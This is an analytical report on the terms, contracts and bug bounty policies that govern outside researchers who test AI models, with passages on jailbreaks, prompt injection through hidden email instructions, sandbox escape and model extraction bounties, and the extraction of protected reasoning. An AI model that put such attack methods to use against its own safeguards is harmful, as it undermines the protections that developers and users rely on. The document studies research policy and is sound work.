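Clauses on automation may also lead evaluators who follow the rules to test something other than the product the public uses. OpenAI forbids individual users to extract output automatically, and Anthropic forbids them to automate access without an API key or explicit permission. Evaluators can usually automate their tests through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. But the public uses the chatbot, which can have its own instructions, features and filters.

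Anthropic bans multiple accounts only when people use them to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send similar prohibited requests. A researcher who openly keeps two accounts to compare harmless answers would probably be fine. Registering as an invented retiree is harder to defend, since both companies require accurate account information.

On training, Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI in one respect. It requires authorization before anyone uses Claude's output to train an AI model, even a small classifier that only sorts answers into safe and unsafe. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract with API and business customers, a customer may train such a classifier but may not distribute it. Other researchers then can't easily check the tool that produced the grades. (A newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.)

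OpenAI's latest policy also states that the training ban covers labels, scores and grading rubrics, and that it applies to evaluation output if someone later uses or supplies that output for training. An evaluator who publishes a model's bad answers so that others can check the results has not obviously broken this rule, but one who gives the same answers to a rival developer to help it train a safer model probably has.

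Publishing findings may also breach a developer's terms of service. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, including "reputational harms". Read literally, this could include an accurate but embarrassing study. The clause probably isn't meant for that, and a court might refuse to read it so broadly, but a researcher with only a consumer account has to rely on Anthropic not to enforce it that way.

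### Testing a product built on another company's model

The model provider's rules also apply inside other companies' products. Anthropic's usage policy binds people who reach Claude through a cloud host and the end users of products that integrate it. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on Claude and invites researchers to attack it, the bank can waive its own terms but can't authorize the attack on Anthropic's behalf. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot with the bank's permission may still be violating Anthropic's policy.

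OpenAI gets a similar result through its contract with the application vendor. The May 2025 agreement prohibits business customers from bypassing OpenAI's safety mitigations or permitting their end users to do so, and makes customers responsible for everything their end users do through their applications. A vendor that pays the public to jailbreak its own product could therefore breach the contract. OpenAI's superseded *Business Terms* required customers to follow the usage policies but had no express clause about safety mitigations.

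Neither company makes an express exception for a vendor that invites jailbreaks of its own chatbot, so a careful vendor has a contractual reason to leave the model out of its testing program. It seems unlikely, though, that either company wants to stop vendors from checking their own products.

### Why a suspension needs no court

A company that objects to a test can sue for breach of contract, or it can restrict or close the tester's account. Closing the account is much easier because the company controls the service and doesn't need a court's approval. The user has already agreed that the company may cut off access.

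OpenAI and Anthropic can also suspend users without much proof. OpenAI may suspend an individual user if it determines that the person broke its rules, or that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. Anthropic may do so without notice if it believes the person breached its terms. Under its usage policy, it may suspend or terminate access merely on suspicion of a violation.

A researcher who thinks this is a mistake has to start the dispute, and both companies accept appeals. If an appeal fails, an individual OpenAI user normally has to try to settle informally for up to 60 days and then go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case. An Anthropic consumer can sue in San Francisco. Neither is likely to recover much, because OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and Anthropic's limit is the same except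 that it counts only six months. For most researchers, losing access matters far more than the money, and Anthropic forbids anyone it has banned from returning through a new account or a colleague's.

Lawsuits are slower, and a company that wants compensation normally has to prove a loss. In its consumer terms, Anthropic tries to make it easier to get an injunction, a court order to stop. Users accept that breaking the rules on use would cause irreparable harm, and they agree not to oppose an injunction or demand that Anthropic prove actual damage. A judge might not feel bound by this. Users also promise to cover Anthropic's expenses from a breach or an alleged breach, including reasonable attorneys' fees. OpenAI asks for a similar promise only from businesses and organizations, and only for claims by third parties.

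OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with organizations that use its API generally rules out liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but not when a customer breaches the restrictions on use. It normally caps total liability at a year's payments, but the cap does not apply to willful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that a tester who deliberately broke a safeguard had committed willful misconduct.

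### The 2024 assessment of seven developers

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues published an assessment of the policies that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere applied to their main AI systems. They checked whether each company offered a public API, information beyond the model's final answers, a program for researchers, a bug bounty, or a legal safe harbor. They also checked whether each company disclosed how it enforced its usage policy, justified its enforcement decisions and allowed appeals.

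| Criterion | Companies that met it in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Access beyond final answers | OpenAI and Meta |
| Researcher access program | OpenAI and Meta; Anthropic in part |
| Legal safe harbor beyond security research | None in full; OpenAI came closest |
| Disclosed enforcement process | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Justification for enforcement decisions | None in full; Google and Inflection in part |
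| Appeals | OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney |

Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research but reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made the promise much less valuable. Meta scored well on access because it published the weights of Llama 2, the numbers that make up the trained model, so researchers could run it on their own machines. But the license ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that "we're going to come find You" if they infringed someone's copyright and cost the company money.

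Cohere had no safe harbor, but its usage policy expressly allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks. Testers had to report harmful output immediately and could use it only to document the attack responsibly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed some of their policies since the assessment began. In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. By October 2025, its usage policies banned unsolicited safety testing. A researcher could argue that the safe harbor amounts to an invitation, but that argument depends on reading the two documents together, and OpenAI may not agree with it. Anthropic had no appeals process in the 2024 assessment, but its consumer terms now direct suspended users to one. It also lets some users in cybersecurity and the life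 sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. The results for the other five companies describe early 2024 and may be out of date.

### Contracts with invited and paid evaluators

Companies commission tests that they forbid others to run. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists jailbreaking, deception and fraud among the subjects of the company's internal and external red teaming. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its usage policies case by case, after considering who they are, what they propose to do, and what safeguards and compliance commitments they offer. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms.

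These private contracts determine how much an evaluator can learn and how much it can make public. METR, for example, saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI now expressly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning by circumventing its safeguards, so an unaffiliated researcher can't try this without breaking the rules.

Ordinary API customers have less access but more freedom to publish. They own the model's output under the May 2025 agreement, which does not itself give OpenAI a general right to review their test results. However, its no-publicity clause bars customers from putting OpenAI's name on their websites or making public statements about their relationship with OpenAI without written permission. Read literally, the clause could cover a web page of benchmark scores, but it is probably meant to stop customers from advertising an endorsement.

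Evaluators need the right model version as much as they need permission to publish. According to Longpre and colleagues, rigorous research often requires the model both before safety training (the base model) and after it, as well as a version that stays fixed during the study. Ordinary contracts don't promise this. OpenAI may update its services periodically, and under the May 2025 agreement it has to notify business customers only when an update materially reduces what the service can do. A safety result could therefore go out of date during a study without any breach of contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer early versions of features "to allow testing and evaluation", but that phrase is part of a disclaimer of warranties, so it gives little support to evaluators who want to attack those features.

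OpenAI's red-teaming network gives its members limited time and limited say in what they investigate. A specialist who works only a few hours a year can check a particular suspicion, but can hardly run a large study or return to see whether a fix worked. OpenAI has discretion over assignments, so it can choose which models and topics members test. In its biology bounty, it also sets the questions.

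The selection of evaluators has a similar problem. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into its programs, and said that applicants without connections might never hear back. They thought this was partly due to a backlog of applications and too few staff to handle them. This evidence comes from informal conversations and is more than two years old. Even if the impression is wrong or outdated, evaluators who hope to be invited back have a conflict of interest, because they have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

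### The companies' reasons

The companies have serious reasons for these rules. A researcher's jailbreak can be identical to a criminal's, so the company can't tell from the text alone who wrote it. If it exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim. Some output, such as working instructions for a weapon, can be dangerous whoever asked for it. A company that had to warn suspects or persuade a court before closing an account would give an attacker time to finish. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that search user content and behavior for signs of violations, and says the company revokes access when it detects someone trying to plan or carry out violence.

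The risks also grow as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) linked that year's changes to its products' growing capabilities and gave particular attention to cybersecurity and agents. Someone who jailbreaks an agent may get it to act on other people's systems, which can do more damage than a bad answer.

OpenAI defends its restrictions on training by arguing that another model can acquire its models' capabilities without their safeguards. A model trained on another's helpful answers may learn the skill but not when to refuse. The ban also has a commercial motive, since it covers only substitutes for OpenAI's own products, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that motive.

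Companies have good reasons to require confidentiality. Details of a safeguard can help people defeat it, and anyone can use a jailbreak that is published before the company fixes it. Companies would also share less with evaluators if they couldn't protect unreleased models and trade secrets. OpenAI might not have given METR the raw reasoning without the agreement that restricted METR.

These arguments justify monitoring, quick suspensions and some secrecy. They are less convincing as a defense of rules that offer no clear route for outsiders willing to identify themselves, because the company then has more information than the text of a prompt. Anthropic's verification programs suggest that some vetting is practical. But Longpre and colleagues identified the cost of distinguishing researchers from impostors as the main difficulty in protecting researchers' accounts.

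### Forbidden does not mean enforced

Terms of service and testing contracts show what a company may do to a tester, but not how many tests it has ignored, how many accounts it has closed, or how many researchers read the rules and chose another project. Researchers have published many jailbreaks of models whose terms prohibited jailbreaking. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but many researchers were still hesitant to red team its models.

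Researchers also can't rely on a company continuing to tolerate violations. OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their terms for individuals that failing to enforce a provision does not waive their right to enforce it later, so a researcher who has openly broken a rule for years could still lose their account for it.

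## What bug bounty programs accept and exclude

Bug bounty programs are one of the few ways AI companies openly permit outsiders to attack their products. This permission covers only what is in scope, and AI companies have mostly set the scope as they would for ordinary software. They want reports of stolen data and hijacked accounts, but are much less willing to pay for evidence that a model gave a harmful or false answer.

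Piao, Li and Woods (2025) measured this pattern in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* by reading the published disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which they define as companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. Their data end in August 2025, and Google and OpenAI have opened new AI programs since then.

### What 264 vendors put in writing

Some companies call themselves AI businesses with little evidence, so the three researchers drew their sample from nine product lists from the market research firm Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and each vendor's own site for a policy, and checked security.txt, a standard file in which a website posts its security contact. This produced 168 documents, which they divided into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor.

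They then split the relevant passages from the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws into 422 pieces and sorted the pieces by theme. Two researchers separately sorted the same random sample of 100 pieces and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The first author sorted the rest.

In the sample, 96 vendors (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40% ran bug bounties, 16% had a policy for reports but didn't pay for them, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that supply models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

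A vendor that doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Piao and colleagues counted 115 vendors that don't mention AI. One of them, Cursor, makes a programming tool and has fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its AI agent. Another 49 of the 115 use bounty platforms whose forms include categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can file a report without knowing if the vendor wants it. Only seven vendors openly refused all AI reports. One of the seven, the travel site Tripadvisor, excluded its AI product as early as December 2018.

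Policies that do mention AI differ a lot by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
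| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's percentages for harmful output and hallucination vary by a few points between passages, so the counts are more reliable. But the counts are so small that if one more vendor had accepted hallucinations instead of excluding them, their acceptance rate would have doubled.

The categories also overlap, because some describe a technique and others a result. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection to reach another customer's data. Vendors almost always accept flaws defined by the security rule they break, such as unauthorized access, so a researcher may do better to title a report "access to other customers' files" than "prompt injection".

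Vendors often explain their exclusions. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said researchers couldn't reproduce the behavior consistently. Four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the behavior. GitHub described accepting a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability.

In the same study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of legal safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. Attention to AI probably didn't cause this difference, because the same companies had more thorough policies in general. They were also much more likely to list the systems in scope (88% against 49%) and to commit to response times (65% against 31%). Counting vendors without any policy, only about one in five offered a safe harbor. These figures include any safe harbor clause, and one written for security research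 may not cover jailbreaking.

### Incidents and scope

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They linked 320 incidents, up to December 2024, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these and misinformation 15%, so content safety problems accounted for 41%. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them.

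This comparison may overstate how poorly the programs match actual incidents. The 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, most of which don't mention AI flaws. It comes to about 13 companies, or roughly a quarter of those that do. The database also relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, so it favors failures that make news over technical flaws that a company may fix without the public hearing about them. And the comparison can't show how many incidents a wider scope would have prevented. Bounties pay people to find flaws that a company doesn't know about, and companies already know that chatbots make things up.

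The study did not cover red teaming or the scope of private bounties at ten vendors, which only invited researchers could see. OpenAI pays for jailbreaks through private programs, so the public policies probably understate how much companies want to know about jailbreaks.

### Whether the attack reaches someone else

In the largest programs, whether an attack qualifies depends largely on whether it affects someone other than the attacker. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts hijackings of a victim's AI agent but not jailbreaks. It also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about the models' reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automation. OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are mild, such as getting a model to use rude language or to repeat something easily found with a search engine.

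A researcher who reports a flaw that doesn't fit the list may still get a reward, case by case. The flaw must create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition could exclude a serious problem just because nobody knows how to fix it.

Microsoft's rules for its Copilot assistant made a similar distinction in late 2024. The company offered $4,000 to $30,000 for serious flaws but typically nothing for a prompt injection whose results only the attacker sees, or for inaccurate or offensive answers. It may have changed these terms since.

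Google's first scope table for AI products excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when the answer was already online (Google, 2023). In October 2025, Google opened a dedicated AI program with rewards of up to $20,000. By then, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. The program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (roughly, a model not behaving as its developer intended), but Google encourages researchers to report them anyway, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

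Google says it rejects jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", as quoted by Piao and colleagues. This is sensible in ordinary software security, where someone who breaks into their own account hurts nobody, and for most rude or silly chatbot answers. But it doesn't fit a jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are not using the product. OpenAI seems to recognize this, since its private program for jailbreaks focuses on biology.

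### Where a jailbreak report can go

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has three main options: an unpaid channel, a private program or an outside buyer.

As of the May 2026 version, Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers can report those problems by email instead, with enough detail for Anthropic to replicate them. The company promises to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days but sets no deadline for emailed reports. Its page on voluntary commitments lists a different email address for these reports.

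OpenAI's private biology program pays well, but its non-disclosure agreement is broad. In the spring 2026 round, a winning prompt had to work on all five of the company's questions, from a fresh chat, without triggering moderation. The agreement covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications with OpenAI. OpenAI can use a successful attack to improve its safeguards, but other developers, whose models might fail in the same way, learn about it only if OpenAI tells them.

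The main outside buyer is 0DIN, a bug bounty program run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, as of June 2026, lists models from more than a dozen companies, including twelve from OpenAI and nine Anthropic products. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safeguards, $2,500 for an escape from the restricted environment in which a model runs code, and its top price, $15,000, for extracting a model's weights or details of its architecture. It doesn't accept jailbreaks of Claude models that only produce information about illegal drugs.

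Safety flaws can also earn researchers much less than security flaws. According to Quinn, OpenAI's safety bounty paid at most $7,500 when it launched, compared with $100,000 in the company's security program. OpenAI may not be typical. Among the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found that 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

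Safety flaws are also harder to trace afterwards. Security researchers use CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalog, to follow a problem from one product to the next. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to some flaws in its own products, but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other unsafe model behavior, and generally not to flaws on its servers. Comparing the safety of AI products by counting CVE entries would therefore miss most of the relevant flaws.

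### Unpaid, unread or unauthorized

"Out of scope" can mean that a company won't pay for a report, that it won't read the report, or that it never authorized the test. These have very different consequences for the researcher, but policies often don't make clear which meaning applies.

A company that doesn't pay for a report may still fix the flaw. Under its 2024 rules, Microsoft gave public credit for some unpaid reports that led to a fix. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that sent AI problems to a separate channel without rewards, including Dropbox, GitHub and OpenAI, which had not yet opened its safety bounty. The main loss is probably that fewer people who hunt bugs for a living look for these problems, since earlier research cited by Piao and colleagues found that bounties increase the number of flaws reported.

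If nobody reads the report, the flaw stays open unless the company finds it some other way. This is likely at many of the 96 vendors with no reporting channel, although a researcher could try customer support. It can also happen at a company whose policy excludes AI entirely. The Greek shopping site Skroutz put its chatbot out of scope, and the Brazilian bank Nubank excluded products built on language models but described the exclusion as temporary. Researchers who get no reply have to choose between publishing the flaw and dropping it.

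An unauthorized test exposes the researcher to the legal and contractual risks that a bounty is supposed to remove. Microsoft's 2024 rules had two lists. The first covered results that researchers could report without breaking the rules but that didn't usually earn money, such as offensive answers. The second covered prohibited conduct, including denial-of-service tests, automated tests that generate a lot of traffic, and access to anyone else's data.

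Anthropic's policy is harder to follow. It lists missing security settings on cookies and denial-of-service attacks together as findings that earn no reward, but only a separate set of research guidelines forbids denial-of-service attacks. The rules on jailbreaks are more confusing. Anthropic asks researchers to report jailbreaks by email, but its usage policy bans jailbreaking without prior authorization. The safe harbor applies to people who research vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and that policy puts jailbreaks outside the program.

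A researcher could reasonably argue that Anthropic's request for detailed, repeatable jailbreaks implies permission to produce them, and Anthropic is unlikely to sue someone for sending what it asked for. But Anthropic has sole discretion to decide who has acted in good faith, and its safe harbor doesn't guarantee that the researcher's account will stay open.

Mozilla can pay a 0DIN contributor for a test that breaches the terms of the company whose model they attacked, so payment doesn't prove that the test was authorized. When a company's program excludes models or software supplied by others, a report can be out of scope and still describe a real flaw in the company's product.

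### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2026, companies with large bounty programs received huge numbers of reports produced with AI, many of which described flaws that did not exist. Google warned in March about a surge of such reports, including hallucinated bugs and others with little impact, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, which covers widely used projects such as the programming language Go.

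Google froze its open-source bug bounty because of automated submissions, the vast majority of which it said were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The freeze doesn't affect reports from before October, and some flaws can still be reported to Google's cloud bounty or other programs. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The frozen program covers published code, not the behavior of Google's AI models, so the freeze did not directly reduce the scope for AI safety research.

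In August, Apple took the milder step of capping open reports, according to Washenko (2026), in *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*, and Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Ticong described concern that credible reports would be delayed. The volume of AI submissions had already caused that kind of harm, according to Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. A cap may help reviewers reach good reports sooner, but it can also make a productive researcher wait to submit the next one.

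Other companies filter reports by quality. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the attack succeeds. It may close false or purely theoretical reports written by scanners or AI models, though it doesn't ban researchers from using AI. Researchers must also sign up with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their HackerOne name, so that Anthropic can tell registered testers from anonymous attackers.

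OpenAI, meanwhile, raised its rewards. In November 2026 it more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The limit for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Some of the bonuses are for high-quality reports, some for repeat contributors and some for testing new features. (Anthropic does nearly the opposite with new features, treating flaws in beta products as non-core for the first month.)

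Google and OpenAI may have reacted differently because they receive different kinds of submissions. Anyone can feed Google's open-source code to a model and ask for a list of bugs, but the code behind ChatGPT isn't public. OpenAI's engineers also use its models to reproduce flaws and test fixes, which may make reports easier to check. OpenAI's higher rewards are for security flaws, which gives researchers another reason to choose those over safety flaws.

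### Good and bad reasons for a narrow scope

The most serious argument for excluding jailbreaks and bad answers is that companies can't fix them one at a time. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's argument that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A programmer can often repair a faulty login page without changing the rest of the product. But stopping a model from giving a certain answer may require more training, which can change other answers and still leave a reworded version of the attack working. Paying a bounty for every variation would be expensive and wouldn't make the model much safer.

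But vendors don't apply this argument consistently. Model extraction and data poisoning often have no simple patch either, yet vendors put them in scope in 15 of 17 stated positions. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. Vendors seem to accept reports of hard-to-fix flaws when they would bear the loss themselves.

The biology program also shows that a company can run a jailbreak bounty if it limits the subject and defines success in advance. Anthropic's classifier bounties work similarly. Such programs address dangers the company has already identified well, but they do little for someone who finds a kind of harm that nobody at the company thought to include.

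The work of triage, checking reports and deciding which ones matter, is a stronger practical argument for excluding safety reports than it was a year ago. Google's freeze is clear evidence that bad reports can overwhelm a well-funded company. Jailbreaks could add to the problem, because anyone with an account can attempt one and an AI model can write endless variations. Still, the surges of reports in 2026 mainly involved ordinary software bugs, and companies responded with measures such as caps and proof requirements, which can apply to reports on any subject. A company could try the same measures on safety reports before deciding to exclude them.

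Companies also need to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single bad answer may be a fluke. OpenAI therefore requires that a hijacking work at least half the time, but that threshold is high for attacks that criminals can easily repeat. If a hidden instruction in an email hijacks an AI assistant one time in ten, it would succeed about 100 times when sent to 1,000 people. Seven such emails to one person would have about a 52% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.9⁷), if each attempt is independent. The attack would be dangerous but would not qualify under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI could instead ask for a success rate measured over many attempts, and accept lower rates when the harm is worse.

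Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors at least give safety problems a dedicated reporting channel, monitor trends in them, and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. This would cost less than a bounty and let outsiders check whether companies act on the reports they don't pay for. Piao and colleagues don't recommend paying for every harmful or false answer, which would be a mistake.

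## What researchers report about threats, lawsuits and bans

Some flaws never reach a bounty program because the people who find them are afraid to report them. Researchers in Britain and the US have told interviewers about flaws kept secret, projects abandoned and talks canceled because of legal risk. Most of this evidence comes from computer science in general. Reports specific to AI are fewer and mainly concern account closures.

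### Interviews with 36 researchers

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had dealt with legal risk in the US or the UK, and eight lawyers and other professionals who together had supported thousands of researchers. The 36 researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews totalled 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research.

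Participants named contract law most often as a source of risk, because essential research often involves possible violations of a system's terms of service. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), which summarizes the study, lists the CFAA second, followed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. This order reflects how often participants mentioned each area of law, not how often it led to a threat. The order probably applies to AI testers too, since account terms forbid much more of their work than anti-hacking law does.

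Some participants had dropped projects or left a field of research. One said of a conference presentation, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on despite the risk. In the worst cases, one participant spent many months in prison, and another lost weight after receiving legal threats over graduate school research.

The most worrying finding is that some researchers "stockpile" security flaws, keeping them secret for fear of legal consequences. The flaws stay unfixed, and the researchers become targets for hackers, bribery and coercion. Three participants described offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. One admitted to being tempted but did not sell. The interviews, with 36 people, show that stockpiling happens, but they can't support the disclose.io post's claim that it happens "at scale".

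Most participants considered lawyers an important resource, although some worried that a lawyer would slow them down or just say no. One lawyer had seen many vendors drop a threat as soon as the researcher's lawyer replied. If that is typical, many threats are weak, and researchers without a lawyer may be giving in to ones that vendors would have dropped after a lawyer's reply.

Universities were less dependable. Some protected their researchers against cease-and-desist letters or in court, but participants' experiences with institutional lawyers were negative on balance. One participant warned that these lawyers are there to protect the university, not the researcher. People who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. This matters for AI because many people who test models uninvited are academics, and an individual with an ordinary account may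 have no institution to protect them.

The study is qualitative, and its authors warn that their data are not comparable in a quantitative sense, so it gives no rates. How they recruited participants also affects what the study can show. Park posted a call for interviewees, *Research on legal risk experiences*, on disclose.io's forum, asking for good and bad experiences, including any in which people "had to think seriously about legal risks". That is broader than a call for victims, but it gave researchers who had never worried about the law no reason to reply.

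In these interviews, vulnerability research had the longest history of legal risk. As threats became more political, the risk was growing fastest in social computing, which includes studies of online platforms. AI evaluation borrows methods from both fields, so AI testers probably face similar kinds of pressure, but the study can't establish whether they face as much.

### Threats are much more common than lawsuits

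For *Under Pressure*, a small survey that again covers security work in general, Doe and Whittaker (2026) collected answers from 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. ("Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist who runs DataBreaches.net.) About half of the respondents, just under 60 people, had received a legal threat.

Only 8% of the people who reported legal threats, about five, also reported a lawsuit. Roughly 20 may have retracted or changed their work, since 63% said they had not. A count of lawsuits in this sample would therefore miss most of the cases in which a legal threat changed what the public got to read. Some employers chose to back down because they didn't want to risk a court case. Other people backed down because they had no employer or lawyer to defend them.

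Threats from criminals seem to have been less effective than legal threats. Among researchers threatened by criminals, 85% did not retract or change their findings, even though some had received death threats. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for legal threats, which includes journalists. One likely reason for the difference is that people often didn't believe the criminals. Of the 25 respondents who reported threats of violence, only six found them credible.

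Fear also affected people who had received no threat. Of all respondents, 44% said that fear of threats had influenced their work, but the question covered threats from criminals as well as legal threats, so the share influenced by fear of legal threats alone is unknown. The respondents were volunteers who saw the survey on websites and social media. Doe and Whittaker expected this recruitment method to attract people with bad experiences and were somewhat surprised that 23% had never received a threat of any kind.

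### Closed accounts at AI companies

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Longpre's group withheld most of the details to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what those researchers tested or whether the companies had good reasons to suspend them.

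The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist who tested whether version 6 of Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted films. The Decoder, an AI news site, tried his method with a prompt asking for a movie scene with Gandalf, and two of the images looked close to the original character. Southen reported that Midjourney had deleted images from his account, banned him and removed him from its group on the chat service Discord. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who worked with Southen, called this retaliation.

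According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or justification. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions because the company gave no refunds, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote that paper, so all of this comes from his side of the dispute.

Despite the ban, Marcus and Southen published their experiments on Midjourney and on OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. In 2025, Disney sued Midjourney over the same kind of output. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, most of the 110-page complaint consists of examples of allegedly infringing images, including one from the prompt "Sulley, animated".

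Another Midjourney user, Boucher, found an exploit by accident while asking for images of a "dystopian resort". He told the Daily Dot that Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about the exploit appeared. The timing suggests that the publicity led to the ban, but the article may have alerted Midjourney that he had broken its rules, which might lead any company to close an account.

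Southen and Boucher lost their accounts after going public. Cases like these give researchers an obvious reason to publish late, anonymously or not at all. Neither case involved a dangerous capability, though, and Southen's findings exposed Midjourney to copyright claims. A company might react more calmly to a report that its model gives bad medical advice, because such a report doesn't give evidence to someone who wants to sue. Both cases also involve the company with the worst record in the 2024 paper, so they are poor evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic usually behaves.

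### OpenAI's accusation against the New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, partly because their chatbots had reproduced its articles word for word. To get this evidence, someone had to prompt the models until they reproduced the text. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and claimed that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" (Carrier Management, 2024). By hacking, OpenAI meant using "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms of use, and it did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

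The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). OpenAI's own filing described the behavior that the prompts revealed as a bug it had committed to fixing.

At a hearing in January 2025, OpenAI's lawyers still argued that the publishers had manipulated their prompts and that most people don't use ChatGPT this way, according to NPR's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). The judge let the main claims proceed that spring and dismissed others.

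This episode is weak evidence that AI researchers face a real legal risk, though Longpre and colleagues cite it as such. The Times was gathering material for its own lawsuit, and OpenAI used the word "hack" to defend itself, without suing anyone over it. OpenAI's argument about unusual prompts is also fair in a dispute over how often a chatbot copies articles. But nearly all red teaming relies on prompts that ordinary users wouldn't write, so a careful researcher could reasonably conclude that OpenAI might describe testing as hacking when it doesn't welcome the work.

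### X's lawsuit against its critics

X Corp., the social media company formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023. CCDH, a nonprofit, had automatically collected public posts to study hate speech on the platform and had published reports criticizing X's moderation. X argued that CCDH had broken X's terms of service, which prohibit such collection, and that the research had cost the company millions of dollars in advertising, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute has filed two briefs supporting CCDH.

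On March 25, 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit under a California law that lets defendants quickly end lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech". The Knight Institute reported that day that he also rejected X's attempt to use a contract term to avoid the high standard for proving defamation.

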